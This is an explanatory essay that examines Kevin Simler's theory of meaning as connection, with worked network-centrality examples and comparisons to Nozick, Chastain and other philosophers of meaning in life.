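# Kevin Simler's "A Nihilist's Guide to Meaning": meaning as connection

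## What the essay argues and where its ideas came from

*A Nihilist's Guide to Meaning* is an essay about what makes things feel meaningful. Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer, published it on his blog, Melting Asphalt, on 11 July 2016. Nihilism here is the view that life and the universe have no ultimate meaning or purpose. Simler accepts this view but asks why people who hold it still find a wedding more meaningful than a day at the office. He answers that a thing feels meaningful in a given setting to the extent that it is connected to other meaningful things there.

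Simler has a degree in philosophy, and on Melting Asphalt he writes about philosophy, human behaviour and occasionally software. In 2012 and 2013 he wrote guest essays on startups and social status for Ribbonfarm, a blog that also published two of the three writers who influenced his ideas about meaning. His first book, *The Elephant in the Brain*, written with the economist Robin Hanson and published in January 2018, is about the hidden motives behind everyday behaviour.

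### From nihilism to a question about feelings

As a science-minded child, Simler came to believe that the world is "all just atoms and the void" and therefore has no deeper point. He rules out Ultimate Meaning, his name for an objective, cosmic purpose to existence. Secular people often reply that you have to make your own meaning. Simler considered that a "consolation prize" and decided to do without either kind of meaning, preferring the writer Alan Watts's view of existence as play.

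Simler returned to the question of meaning because three bloggers he trusted, Sarah Perry, David Chapman and Venkatesh Rao, kept writing about meaning as something a person could experience, invest, manufacture or destroy. He couldn't work out what they were describing, so he set the metaphysical question aside and asked a psychological one: if no Ultimate Meaning exists, what do people perceive when they call something meaningful?

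Simler first answers that people who find something meaningful are having a feeling. A letter from an old friend produces it, while an electric toothbrush does not, although the toothbrush is more useful. He compares this feeling to the sense of beauty. People crave both, have both in response to things outside themselves, and roughly agree about what causes each, though they differ by temperament and culture. People can find a wedding meaningful without Ultimate Meaning, just as they can enjoy a beautiful thing without a metaphysical theory of beauty.

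How meaningful something feels depends heavily on context, the setting in which someone judges it. A wedding matters much more to the couple than to a stranger. Events in a dream can seem intensely meaningful and lose nearly all of that meaning when the dreamer wakes. Simler also uses the example of Chekhov's gun, the dramatist's rule that a gun displayed early in a play must go off before the end. The same gun would be a meaningful prop if it went off later and mere set dressing if it never did.

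Simler credits Chapman with a similar case from ordinary life. An extramarital affair feels full of meaning while it lasts, but years after the lovers part, most of that meaning is gone. Simler supposes the affair would have kept much of its meaning if they had left their spouses and married each other. So an event's meaning can keep changing after it ends, depending on whether it leads to anything.

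### The definition

Simler moves from these cases to a hypothesis: "A thing X will be perceived as meaningful in context C to the extent ..."

X can be an object, an event, an experience or a whole life. "To the extent" makes meaning a matter of degree, so people will perceive more meaning when the connections are more numerous or stronger. "Connected" is the broadest term. Most connections are causal (X influences Y), and some are epistemic (X explains or justifies Y). Simler also includes links within a story, and even coincidences. He borrows from Perry the idea of picturing connections as arrows pointing out from a thing, and he suggests gauging them by imagining the thing gone. He concedes that "other meaningful things" makes the definition circular, and he avoids an endless circle by relying on a few things that people take to be meaningful in themselves, such as God or human life.

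This breadth makes his own example harder to explain. A toothbrush prevents tooth decay, and its owner presumably cares about his health, so the toothbrush has a causal link to something that matters. The letter may change nothing. For the letter to be more meaningful than the toothbrush, its link to a friendship must count for more than the toothbrush's link to healthy teeth, but Simler gives no rule for weighing different kinds of link.

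Simler's definition says when a thing will be "perceived" as meaningful, so read strictly, it predicts a feeling. Yet Simler also argues that people can be wrong about meaning. You may think your job is meaningful, and a friend may tell you that it has no real effect on the outcomes you care about. Simler points out that this would be a disagreement about facts. He is therefore making a psychological claim, that people feel meaning where they detect connections, and setting a standard, that the feeling is correct only where the connections exist. The definition's wording covers the psychological claim, but much of what he later concludes about jobs and lives relies on the standard.

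### What the feeling is for

Simler joins the two claims with an evolutionary explanation. People are always asking themselves, "Why am I bothering to do this?" They have a reason to continue if the activity feels meaningful, and to look for something else if it doesn't. He compares the sense of meaning to boredom, which also prompts people to make better use of their time, but the sense of meaning concerns the deepest and longest-term effects of what they do. Someone with this sense would waste less effort on dead ends and keep more control over the course of their life.

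Nobody senses long-term influence directly, though. Simler supposes that people evolved to pursue cues that usually accompany it, so the cues can mislead them and other people can exploit the cues. His example is a charismatic chief executive who talks in grand terms about the company's mission. The employees feel a strong sense of meaning, but often the company changes the world much less than the speech implied. Their feeling depends on the connections they believe in, so "connected" in the definition has to mean "apparently connected" when the definition is used to predict what someone will feel. It can be taken literally only when judging whether the feeling is right.

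The evidence for this story is thin. Simler infers that the craving for meaning is adaptive from its universality, for which he cites no data. Even if all humans do crave meaning, the craving could be a by-product of something else that evolution favoured. Survey research offers his account some indirect support. *Life is Pretty Meaningful*, a review of psychological work, reports that diverse samples of people rate the meaning in their lives significantly above the midpoint of the scale, and suggests that meaning must be commonplace if it plays a role in adaptation. This fits Simler's picture of a feeling that is normally present and whose absence is a warning, but it would fit a by-product equally well.

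### Perry's arrows

The picture of arrows comes from Sarah Perry's *Meaning and Pointing*, published on Ribbonfarm in October 2015. Perry begins with derealization, a state in which the world stops feeling real, and asks how everyone else constructs a solid and meaningful world from their experiences. Her answer starts with pointing. She retells an observation by the anthropologist Charles Goodwin, who watched an archaeology student on a dig. The student called his supervisor's name, waited until he had her attention, pointed to a feature on a map, and then nodded towards a spot on the ground. This indicated a third thing, the correspondence between the map and the ground. He then checked that she had understood, because pointing requires someone to receive it.

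Perry notes that the English word "meaning" covers both what a word refers to and the larger significance people have in mind when they ask about the meaning of life. Many other languages also use one word for both. Perry attributes people's expectation that life must point to something, as a word does, to "semantic contamination", the tendency of a word used in one sense to bring its other senses to mind.

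Perry applies this idea to the work of the social psychologist Roy Baumeister to show that it is more than a pun. In *Meanings of Life* (1991), Baumeister drew on psychology, history, anthropology and sociology to examine how people make sense of their lives. According to Psychiatric Times, he concluded that people need life to make sense in at least four ways, which he called needs for meaning. Perry reads each of these needs as a form of pointing.

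| Need | What it requires | Perry's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A link between present activity and future goals | The present points to the future |
| Value | A belief that one's conduct is right and justifiable | Justifications point to a final value, which points to nothing else |
| Efficacy | A sense of control over one's life and surroundings | The self points to the world |
| Self-worth | A sense of being valuable compared with others | Comparison points between the self and others |

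Some of these readings are better than others. Purpose and efficacy already look like arrows. Self-worth is a comparison, and calling a comparison "pointing" stretches the word. An ultimate value is where the pointing stops, so the theory needs something that pointing can't supply. Simler's definition has the same gap.

Some experimental evidence supports giving purpose first place. In *Family and Meaning*, Lambert, Baumeister and colleagues had some participants think about their families and others think about a control topic, and the first group reported more meaning in life. In a second, correlational study of 220 people, all four needs helped to account statistically for the link between family and meaning. In a third study, an experiment with 128 people, thinking about family raised meaning, efficacy and purpose, but only purpose accounted for the effect on meaning. These studies don't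 test Perry's reading directly, though purpose is the need that most resembles an arrow.

Simler keeps the arrows but drops the linguistics. That seems wise, since a shared word is evidence about how people talk, and Perry leaves open whether the pointing sense got into "the meaning of life" through contamination or natural extension. He also changes the arrows so that they mostly represent influence. A word doesn't influence the thing it names, and the student's trowel did nothing to the ground it helped to identify.

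The two writers differ over coincidence as well. Perry noticed that the word "kill" appears seven times at the end of both the Doors' song "The End" and the Seven Kill Stele, a text by Zhang Xianzhong. She looked for an allusion, found what seemed to be chance, and concluded that the match was not meaningful in the pointing sense, though such matches can feel as if they are. Simler, however, includes coincidences in his list of connections. The two also take opposite views of illusion. Perry thinks some false beliefs, such as an exaggerated sense of control, are healthy because they keep people oriented, whereas Simler describes employees with a false sense of mission as being duped.

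### Chapman, Rao and the unread classics

David Chapman's online book *Meaningness* had a less visible influence on the essay. Chapman coined the word "meaningness" for the quality of being meaningful or meaningless. He insists that this is a quality and not a thing, much as Simler denies that meaning is a substance. In *Preview: eternalism and nihilism*, a chapter of the book, Chapman describes meaning as real but not definite, and as neither objective nor subjective. Simler reaches a similar view, describing meaning as a feeling that has "some entanglements with reality". However, Chapman says at the outset that his book has nothing to do with the meanings of words and road signs, whereas Perry finds her main idea in them. Simler draws on both writers without mentioning this difference.

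Simler took the metaphor of meaning as an investment from Venkatesh Rao, whom he credits with the idea that ancestors invest meaning in their descendants. The probable source is Rao's Ribbonfarm post *Immortality Begins at Forty* (2016), which uses similar wording and appeared less than three months before Simler's essay. Rao argues that at about forty it stops being worth anyone's while to "manufacture and invest meaning in you". From then on, people have to repay a debt they didn't know they had by creating "meaning games" for the young. Simler also speaks of a debt, which he says people mostly pay forward, but he makes the investment literal: parents gave up options and made sacrifices, and the child is the result. Rao is more disenchanted than Simler. He describes culture as the art of keeping up a "disturbing rumor that reality is meaningful", while Simler thinks the rumour is at least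 partly true.

Simler doubts that any of the three would endorse how he used their work. He also admits that he had read none of the classic literature on the subject and was "almost certainly reinventing the wheel". The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom he cites only for a thought experiment, had indeed already proposed a theory of meaning as connection.

### Does "made of atoms" imply "meaningless"?

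Chapman objects to the kind of reasoning Simler begins with. In *Nihilistic reasoning errors*, he observes that the argument that everything is meaningless because it is just made of atoms has a premise and a conclusion but no steps connecting them. He is writing about nihilists in general and doesn't mention Simler. He adds that many arguments against the existence of meaning prove too much, since they would also show that wings, colours and frogs don't exist.

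Simler draws a narrower conclusion from the atoms, that there is no Ultimate Meaning, and Chapman agrees. *No extra-special fancy meanings* lists ultimate, cosmic and objective meanings among the things we don't have and can't get. The inference still has a gap. The absence of purpose from physics shows that there is none only if a purpose would have to appear in physics, and Simler doesn't argue that it would. But very little depends on this inference. His account of meaning starts from the word "supposing", and a believer who rejects the supposition can still use the definition, with God as the thing that is meaningful in itself.

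A second complaint of Chapman's comes closer to describing Simler. In *Lite nihilism, on the way to completion*, Chapman describes people who deny only the special kinds of meaning and then dismiss the ordinary kinds as second-rate. He agrees with the denial but thinks the dismissal is a mistake. The younger Simler, who talked of a consolation prize, fits the description well. By 2016 he had mostly moved on, since he treats the meaning of weddings and old letters as real enough to need explaining. He also avoids another error on Chapman's list, which is to conclude that meaning is an illusion because it is an evolved brain function. Simler accepts that the feeling evolved but holds that it usually tracks something real. His older attitude survives in the remark that anyone who keeps asking why human life is meaningful must "gaze into the dark abyss". Chapman, who answers most justifications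 for lite nihilism with "So what?", would want to know what makes it an abyss.

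## How to work out the meaning of something by Simler's definition

Simler's definition and examples imply a method, though he doesn't set one out. You first choose a context and decide which things in it are meaningful in themselves. Then you draw arrows from the thing you are judging to whatever it affects or explains. Finally, you ask how much the other meaningful things in the context would change if the thing you are judging were gone. This last step, the removal test, sometimes gives a different result from drawing the arrows.

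### Context, sources and arrows

The first step is to choose the context, because it determines which effects count. In his Melting Asphalt essay, Simler writes that early hires at a growing startup are more meaningful than later ones, largely because they have more influence on how the company develops. This is true in the context of the company, but whether an employee was the third person to join or the three-hundredth hardly matters to her children.

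The next step is to identify the axiomatic sources, the things that people in that context take as meaningful in themselves. A training course might matter because it improves a nurse's work, which matters because it helps a patient recover. If the recovery also had to get its meaning from something else, and so on without end, the chain would never reach anything meaningful in itself. The definition doesn't specify what the sources are, so a founder who regards the company's survival as an end in itself and an employee who cares only about its customers can both apply it correctly and still disagree about the meaning of the same job.

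The next step is to identify the arrows. The Constitution, which Simler considers by far the most meaningful document in the United States, has causal arrows to the structure of the government and to many other institutions. An explanatory arrow might run from a diagnosis to the symptoms it accounts for. Narrative arrows can point backwards in time. Simler notes that the prophecies of Jesus's coming made his life relevant to the distant past. Arrows also differ in strength. Hiring someone affects a startup much more than restocking the kitchen does. Simler offers no scale, so anyone applying the definition has to estimate the strengths.

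Simler treats fame as a multiplier, so a larger audience extends the influence of work that already matters but adds nothing to work that doesn't. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that every impression on an audience is another arrow, or connection. He counts human lives as meaningful in themselves, so a video that a million people watched and forgot would have a million arrows to meaningful things. To avoid this result, he would have to count an impression as an arrow only if it makes some real difference to the viewer.

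### The removal test

Simler applies the removal test to the Constitution and argues that if it had never existed, the United States would be a very different place for everyone who lives there. But the test has to compare what happened with what would probably have happened instead. Without the Constitution, Americans would still have had a government under the Articles of Confederation, which they might have amended. After more than two centuries, nobody can estimate with much confidence how different the country would be today.

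The result also depends on when the thing is removed. If an early hire designed a company's product and taught others to maintain it, her resignation today might change very little, although the company might not exist if she had never joined. Simler uses both versions of the test. He imagines that the Constitution never existed, and he imagines a worker asking what would happen if he quit. The second version is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to stay in a job, since past contributions will stand either way.

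The test also misses some kinds of meaning, because it measures only the meaning that a thing gets from its effects. It works poorly for narrative arrows, since the prophets would have written the same words whether or not anyone fulfilled them. It can't detect axiomatic meaning at all. For example, a patient's recovery might affect nobody else, yet most people would call it meaningful.

### Revere and Dawes

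Simler's most detailed example comes from the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy. On the night of 18 April 1775, Paul Revere and William Dawes both rode out of Boston to warn that British troops were marching, but Americans remember Revere. Simler explains that Revere knew people in each town and had to tell only one of them, who told the rest, while Dawes knocked on strangers' doors. Revere's influence spread further, so by Simler's definition his ride was more meaningful. Malcolm Gladwell had made a similar argument in *The Tipping Point*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Mailbag* quotes David Hackett Fischer's historical finding behind it, that Dawes failed to wake the town fathers or militia commanders in Roxbury, Brookline, Watertown and Waltham.

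Dawes was better connected than this suggests, at least in Boston. Boston 1775's *Mr. Adjutant Daws & the Sergeants* (2019) describes him as the adjutant of the town's militia regiment, a job in which he must have met all its officers and most of its men. The article also criticises the membership lists that Fischer used to compare the Patriots' networks. For example, they include a Masonic lodge that Revere helped to lead, but no other lodges and no churches or military units. Even so, the article accepts Fischer's conclusion that Revere's network was important. Dawes's contacts in Boston also wouldn't have helped him much in Waltham.

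Revere's ride may have made little difference, despite his wider reach. Bell (2014) in effect runs the removal test in *Did Paul Revere's Ride Really Matter?* by imagining that a British patrol had captured Revere early on. Dawes reached Lexington with the same message about half an hour after Revere, at least four hours before dawn. In Concord, people were already moving the weapons that the British had come to destroy. Bell concludes that the expedition would still have failed, fighting would probably still have broken out, and the Patriots would still have besieged Boston that evening.

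The ride did have some effect. Bell thinks that without Revere the alarm would have spread more slowly and less widely, and the British would probably have had an easier march through west Cambridge, where both sides suffered their worst losses. So the ride has little meaning in the context of the campaign, more in the context of the men who fought on that road, and still more in the context of American memory, largely because of Longfellow's poem about it.

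This case also shows that testing things one at a time makes people who back each other up look less important than they are as a group. Removing either Revere or Dawes changes little, partly because the other was still riding. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Paul Revere Wasn’t the Only Midnight Rider Who Dashed Through the Darkness*, many riders raised the alarm that night. Removing all of them might have mattered a great deal, even if no single one was essential.

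### Replaceable workers and pointless jobs

Workers who are easy to replace have the same problem. Simler expects them to wonder what difference it would make if they quit, and so to find their work less meaningful. He connects this to Karl Marx's idea of alienation, which he describes as industry cutting workers off from the final product, from one another and from consumers. Each of these separations removes an arrow. He argues that offices also cut workers off, because a corporation runs better when its employees are interchangeable and therefore has an incentive to become a bureaucracy. This raises efficiency and profits but makes the work less meaningful.

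Yet Simler also calls factory jobs "fundamentally worthwhile", since the products wouldn't get made without someone on the assembly line. Here he imagines removing the job, whereas before he imagined removing the worker. A person can do necessary work and still feel dispensable, because someone else would take over if they left.

The anthropologist David Graeber wrote that huge numbers of people in Europe and North America spend their working lives on tasks they secretly believe nobody needs to do. If they are right, even removing the job would change nothing. Simler isn't sure he agrees with everything Graeber says, but he thinks many jobs, and even entire industries, are zero-sum or exploitative. But a zero-sum job can still pass the removal test. If two rival salespeople cancel out each other's efforts, removing one has an obvious effect, because the other wins the customers. You would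 have to remove both to see that the customers gain nothing from either.

Graeber's claim also rests on what workers believe, and on Simler's account workers can be wrong. Suppose an analyst writes a monthly report that she hopes will improve patient care. If nobody reads it, she is mistaken about its meaning, and a friend could show her this by checking whether anyone has opened the file. She could also be mistaken if she thinks nobody reads the report when a ward manager uses it to plan staffing. But if the friend says that patients don't matter, facts can't settle the argument, because he is rejecting the source of the report's meaning.

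### A formula for the arrows

In an endnote, Simler suggests that graph theory could make his definition rigorous and asks, "Anyone care to take a stab?" Nobody seems to have published an answer. *Networks of Meaning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes meaning as a "self-supporting network" of people, memories, ideas and works of art, but it offers no formula. The following one is an illustration and not Simler's own:

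m(i) = b(i) + a × Σⱼ w(i,j) × m(j)

Here m(i) is the meaning of thing i, and b(i) is whatever meaning it has axiomatically. w(i,j) is the strength of the arrow from i to j, and Σⱼ means adding up the results for every j. The constant a, set here at 0.5, makes meaning fade with each step away from its source.

Consider a hospital example with four items: a patient's recovery, a nurse's work, a trainer's work and a report that nobody reads. The recovery has b = 1 and no outgoing arrows. The nurse's work affects the recovery with a strength of 0.8. The nurse's work and the trainer's work affect each other with a strength of 1 in each direction. The report affects nothing. Only the recovery has any axiomatic meaning, because the example scores the staff's work and not their lives.

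The recovery scores 1 and the report scores 0. The nurse scores 0.5 × (0.8 + the trainer's score), and the trainer scores half as much as the nurse. Combining these gives nurse = 0.4 + 0.25 × nurse, so the nurse scores 0.533 and the trainer 0.267. Of the nurse's score, 0.4 comes directly from the patient. The other 0.133 comes from a loop in which the nurse influences the trainer, who influences the nurse, who helps the patient.

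The table shows how the scores change under other assumptions.

| | Formula as given | Nurse easy to replace | Every b = 0 | Every b = 1 | Plain eigenvector (only ratios matter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nurse | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0 | 2.533 | 1 |
| Trainer | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0 | 2.267 | 1 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the formula, nihilism means setting every b to 0. The arrows remain and the nurse still helps the patient, but nothing has any meaning to pass on. A nihilist of this kind can therefore accept every fact about the hospital.

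Suppose that if the nurse left, a replacement would supply three quarters of the nurse's effect on the patient. Only a quarter of the 0.8 depends on this nurse, so for the removal test the arrow counts as 0.2, and the nurse's score falls to 0.133. Both scores are correct, but the higher one describes what the nurse does, and the lower one describes what the hospital would lose if the nurse left. The trainer's score also falls to a quarter of what it was, although the trainer is doing the same work.

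You can't run this test just by deleting the nurse from the network, because b would still fix the recovery's score at 1 even though the patient would be worse off. Deletion does show how much other items' scores depend on the one you remove. *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006) defines the "key player" as the person whose removal would most reduce a group's total activity. In its example, one player bridges two tightly knit groups of five. When influence fades slowly enough with distance, a neighbour of the bridge has the highest centrality (9.17 against the bridge's 8.33), but removing the bridge lowers the group's total activity more (41.67 against 40.33). When influence fades faster, the neighbour comes first on both measures. So counting arrows and testing removal can give different rankings even when nobody is replaceable.

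The choice of *a* matters in the hospital too. At 0.9 the nurse would score 3.79, far more than the recovery that gives the nurse's work its meaning, and most of that score would come from the nurse and trainer repeatedly adding to each other's scores. At 1 these additions would never shrink, and the equations would have no solution. Simler doesn't say in his essay what *a* should be. The scores are useful for seeing how the definition behaves, but they aren't measurements.

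### Why the circle needs an anchor

The formula is a version of Katz centrality, which the statistician Leo Katz introduced in 1953 to measure people's status in a social network. Katz was interested in endorsements, so he counted all the paths leading to a person and gave longer ones less weight. Vigna (2009) notes in *Spectral Ranking* that a network of influence calls for counting the paths leading out from a person instead, which suits Simler's outgoing arrows. *Spectral Ranking* also describes how Charles Hubbell extended Katz's measure in 1965 by letting each member start with a different amount of status from outside the network. This amount, which Hubbell called a boundary condition, is b in the formula.

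Hubbell's change is essential here. Katz gave every member the same starting amount, so a member nobody endorses keeps that amount as its status, as *PageRank* (2010) illustrates. If every item in the hospital started with 1, the unread report would be as meaningful as the patient's recovery.

Eigenvector centrality, a better-known related method, has no outside input. It gives each item a score proportional to the total score of the things it points to, weighted by the strength of the arrows. The method seems suited to Simler's circular definition, and Lizardo (2025) argues that it is more than a mathematical fix because it can describe how status spreads through a network. But in the hospital example, it gives the nurse and the trainer equal scores and the recovery 0. The recovery scores 0 because it points to nothing, so the nurse's help to the patient adds nothing to the nurse's score.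 *A control analysis perspective on Katz centrality* (2017) points out that in some directed networks even an item that links two others can score zero.

Two committees that existed only to send each other minutes would score as highly by this method as the nurse and the trainer, but they would score 0 by the anchored formula. Removing them would hardly matter to anyone else. A chess club is different, even if it has no effect on the outside world, because its members affect each other and their lives have axiomatic meaning on the secular view.

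The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Eigenmorality*, tried the unanchored method on another circular definition, in which a moral person is someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. He imagined a society in which 98% of people are kind to each other and cruel to the remaining 2%, who are kind to each other and cruel in return. The majority scores as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil, because a large enough group can get a high score from its own members' cooperation with each other.

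Simler clearly favours the anchored version, since he insists that "the buck has to stop somewhere". The drawback is that someone has to decide what gets a b above 0. Aaronson concedes that choosing between versions of his own measure is a moral judgement, and choosing the b values is the same kind of judgement.

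## How to test whether meaning is connection

Simler's psychological claim and his standard for real meaning need different tests. Surveys and experiments can test the claim about what people feel, because they show what leads people to report meaning, but they can't show whether those people are right. To test the standard, you have to look for cases where something has many connections but little meaning, or few connections but a lot of meaning. Philosophers have argued over such cases since Robert Nozick proposed a similar theory 35 years before Simler.

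### Nozick's theory

Nozick presented the theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) and returned to it in *The Examined Life* (1989). According to Moncavo's *Buscando conexões* (2023), Nozick began with two common beliefs, that death takes away life's meaning and that only God can supply it. He rejected both, because living forever wouldn't automatically make a life meaningful, and few people would be satisfied to learn that God had created them to provide carbon dioxide for plants. But he thought both beliefs expressed a worry about limits. A life of disconnected moments has the narrowest limits, a life planned around one's own comfort has slightly wider ones, and a life devoted to children, justice or truth has wider ones still. For Nozick, a life gains meaning by reaching past its own limits and connecting with something valuable.

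Someone can always question a thing's meaning by taking a wider view. Nozick asks how important even a messiah would be if his work affected only the third planet of a minor star. If everything had to get its meaning from something larger, only something without limits could end the questioning, and Nozick didn't want meaning to depend on whether such a thing exists. His solution was that the thing you connect with needs to have value, but not meaning. Chang and Pitassi (2020), in *The Relational Account of Meaning in Life*, explain that this stops the regress because a thing has intrinsic value in itself, whereas you have to look beyond it to find its meaning.

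Nozick's way of ending the chain is tidier than Simler's. Simler ends it with things that have "inherent or axiomatic meaning", which is awkward if meaning consists of connections. In the hospital example, Nozick could say that the patient's recovery has value but no meaning, and the nurse's score would stay the same.

Moncavo objects that if you can ask why a messiah matters on such a small planet, you can ask the same about anything valuable there, so Nozick has merely decided to stop asking. The best reply is that a wider view doesn't affect value in the way it affects meaning. For example, pain is just as bad on a small planet as on a large one. Someone who denies that anything has intrinsic value won't accept this reply, but they wouldn't accept Simler's axiomatic sources either.

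In *The Meanings of Life*, Schmidtz (2001) tries to explain meaning without a final source. He suggests that people can give meaning to one another, just as they give meaning to the words they use. But two committees that exist only to send each other minutes don't make each other meaningful, so if people can, it is probably because people already matter.

Nozick also separates value from importance, which he understands as having an impact. He thinks chess has value but no importance, because it has no effect beyond itself. Simler's arrows mostly measure importance. He needs the axiomatic sources to bring in value, and many of the problems with his definition arise when something's importance doesn't match its value.

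### Does the connection have to point outwards?

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz objects that some meaningful achievements are internal, such as overcoming an addiction or being true to oneself. He counts scientific discovery as internal too, because knowledge is in the knower. Chang and Pitassi suggest, on Nozick's behalf, that a physicist who discovers a particle connects with a fact about the world, and that a brave person may connect with an objective moral good.

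Simler can't easily use these replies, because discovering a particle doesn't influence the particle. He could point to the discovery's effects, or to the recovering addict's family. But suppose the addict has no family and recovers alone, a month before dying. Many people would still find the recovery meaningful. Simler could answer that it affects the addict's own life, which is meaningful in itself. That answer works, but it also gives an arrow to the electric toothbrush and every other private comfort that improves a life.

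Chang and Pitassi give a counterexample to Nozick's theory based on Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. In one version, the gods let him lie unconscious on the mountaintop, enjoying total inactivity. In the other, he gets exactly as much pleasure from a machine. On Nozick's theory, only the second Sisyphus's life gains meaning, because only he connects with something outside himself. Chang and Pitassi find this implausible, and they seem right. However, the example doesn't count against Simler, because of the direction of his arrows. The machine affects Sisyphus, but Sisyphus affects nothing, so no arrow points outwards from either version of him and both get the same score.

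### A valuable connection or a felt one

In *The Meaning of Life*, Brooks (2021) revises Nozick's theory by requiring the connection itself to be valuable too. On his definition, a life has meaning if and only if it "forms a valuable connection to some value". The person doesn't have to seek the connection, and the value can lie within the person. Sisyphus can therefore have meaning for others as a warning not to defy the gods, although he never wanted to be one.

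Brooks's change would help Simler with the letter and the toothbrush. Both have links to something valuable, but people care much more about being linked to a friend than to a cleaning device. However, the change makes the definition hard to test, because whenever a connection seems to produce no meaning, you can say it wasn't valuable. Brooks also counts anything that somebody values for its own sake as valuable, and accepts that he can't always tell meaning from animal pleasure. If a man finds meaning in scratching an itch, Brooks would call him wrong but not confused about the concept.

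Chastain (2021), in *Deep Personal Meaning*, focuses more on the things people find meaningful than on whole lives. He thinks a place, memory or relationship is personally meaningful to you because it gives you a sense of connection with the world, other people or yourself. The opposite is feeling alienated, empty or fake. He contrasts personal meaning with impersonal meaning, which a law can have if it produces the good effects it was meant to have, even if nobody feels attached to it.

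This distinction suggests that Simler's definition covers two kinds of judgement. The old friend's letter is personally meaningful, while the Constitution, in most of Simler's discussion, is impersonally meaningful. Causal arrows explain the Constitution's meaning well but the letter's badly, and the reverse is true of a sense of connection.

Chastain concedes that "connection" is an irreducible metaphor, so he comes close to explaining one feeling by renaming it. His account does allow for mistakes. Someone who expects a new car to make her feel whole may feel empty again within weeks. But she has misjudged her own future feelings, whereas Simler's deluded employee has misjudged what his company does. Someone whose work changes nothing, but who never stops feeling connected by it, is mistaken by Simler's standard but not by Chastain's.

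### Influence that does harm

Simler's examples of intense meaning include joining Genghis Khan's early army and joining ISIS, as its recruits saw it. He compares both to the early days of a startup and calls the experience a "heady dose of meaning". This is plausible as psychology. *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues, 2013) similarly lists the terrorist with the missionary and the political activist as people who might have highly meaningful lives without being happy.

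Simler's definition is alarming as a standard, because a massacre changes human lives a great deal and so does well on the removal test. Simler awards "full meaning-points" for helping others, but his definition doesn't subtract any for killing them.

You could repair this by giving harmful arrows a minus sign. Suppose a recruit's work helps his comrades with strength 0.6, harms some villagers with strength 0.9, and helps build a new state with strength 0.8. The recruit thinks his comrades and the state matter in themselves, but the villagers don't. An outsider thinks the comrades and the villagers matter in themselves, but the state doesn't. With *a* at 0.5, as before, the scores are as follows.

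| | Comrades | Villagers | State | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit's view | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Outsider's view, no minus sign | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Outsider's view, with minus sign | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.15 |

Without the minus sign, the outsider has to rate the recruit's work slightly more meaningful than the recruit does, whereas the minus sign puts the score below zero. Chastain notes that the philosopher Iddo Landau has suggested immorality can produce this kind of negative meaning, and Nozick also thought unethical conduct made a life less meaningful.

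The sign also improves other people's scores. Say a driver helps the recruit's work with a strength of 0.5 and an informer obstructs it equally. Without signs, both score 0.19. With signs, the driver scores about −0.04 and the informer about 0.04, because obstructing something harmful multiplies two negatives.

If you give the recruit himself a negative score, and not just his work, the same multiplication counts torturing him as meaningful. To avoid this, you would have to keep the value of a person's life separate from the score of what he does with it. It would also be better to total good and harm separately, because in a combined total a doctor who cures a hundred patients and poisons a hundred others could score zero, the same as a hermit.

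Even with the sign, the table doesn't give the recruit a reason to leave, because he doesn't count the villagers and his own score is still 0.70. Simler's friend with the facts could help if the recruit wrongly believed the new state would bring peace, but not if he didn't care who died.

Chastain hopes that the feeling itself will discourage harm. A member of a hate group gets his sense of belonging by cutting himself off from everyone outside it, so Chastain thinks the member would feel more connected in a group that loved everyone. He may be right, but a shared enemy can make a group closer, and a universal group might offer a much weaker bond. *Almost Everyone Loses Meaning in Life From Social Exclusion* offers Chastain some support. It compared victims of exclusion with people who chose to reject someone and people who had to, and found that rejecters lose meaning too. But rejecting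 someone ends a relationship as well as hurting a person, so the loss of meaning may come from the lost relationship rather than from guilt.

### Music and the experience machine

Simler says that music almost always feels meaningful, and admits that he is only "maybe beginning" to understand why. A song heard alone may change nothing beyond the listener's mood for a few minutes. Music is also an odd example for him, because he had earlier adopted Alan Watts's comparison of existence to music as a substitute for meaning.

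Simler could say that a melody has internal connections, as a play does, so that an early theme becomes significant when it returns, like Chekhov's gun. But a crossword also has many internal connections, and few people are moved by one. He could also say that music reminds people of friends, places and their own past. This would explain why a wedding song moves people, but not why an unfamiliar piece can affect someone the first time they hear it.

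Schmidtz describes a similar experience without music. He and his wife got up at four in the morning to see glowworms in a New Zealand cave, and he cherishes the memory because the trip celebrated their life together. The philosopher Richard Taylor also saw glowworms in New Zealand, but he took them as a picture of pointlessness. The worms had the same influence on the world in both cases, and Schmidtz explains the difference by what they symbolised to the viewer. His explanation is closer to Perry's original idea of pointing than to the causal arrows Simler made from it.

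The experience machine, which Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a harder case that Simler discusses at length. It would give you any experiences you wanted, and you wouldn't know that they were simulated. In Simler's version, you enter alone and permanently, and your friends and family inside are all simulated.

Life inside the machine might feel as meaningful as Harry Potter's. Simler answers that it would have no meaning from the outside, because you would have turned your real life into a causal dead-end. You know this when you choose whether to enter, so if you care about your children, you can't abandon them for the machine.

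This is a good answer for a parent. But the definition makes meaning relative to a context, and life in the simulation has high meaning in the context of the simulation and none in the context of the real world. The real world is the right context because the person choosing already cares about someone in it. Someone with no family, friends or useful work would leave nothing behind by entering, so Simler's answer gives that person no reason to refuse. Nozick's answer does, because he thought that people want to do things and not just experience doing them, and that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it. Schmidtz gives a small real example. His sister was marvelling at a cave in a desert museum until she touched the wall and found it was concrete. She was disappointed, even though she hadn't lost any influence over anything.

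A shared simulation would distinguish the two theories more clearly. Brooks imagines a man called Neo who lives in a simulation with other real people, all of whom love him and treat him as they would outside it. Neo has the same causal influence on them in either world, so Simler's account implies that his life would be equally meaningful in both. Brooks expects many readers to find more meaning in the real version. If you share that reaction, real meaning must involve more than influence, but if you don't, Simler's account has passed a difficult test.

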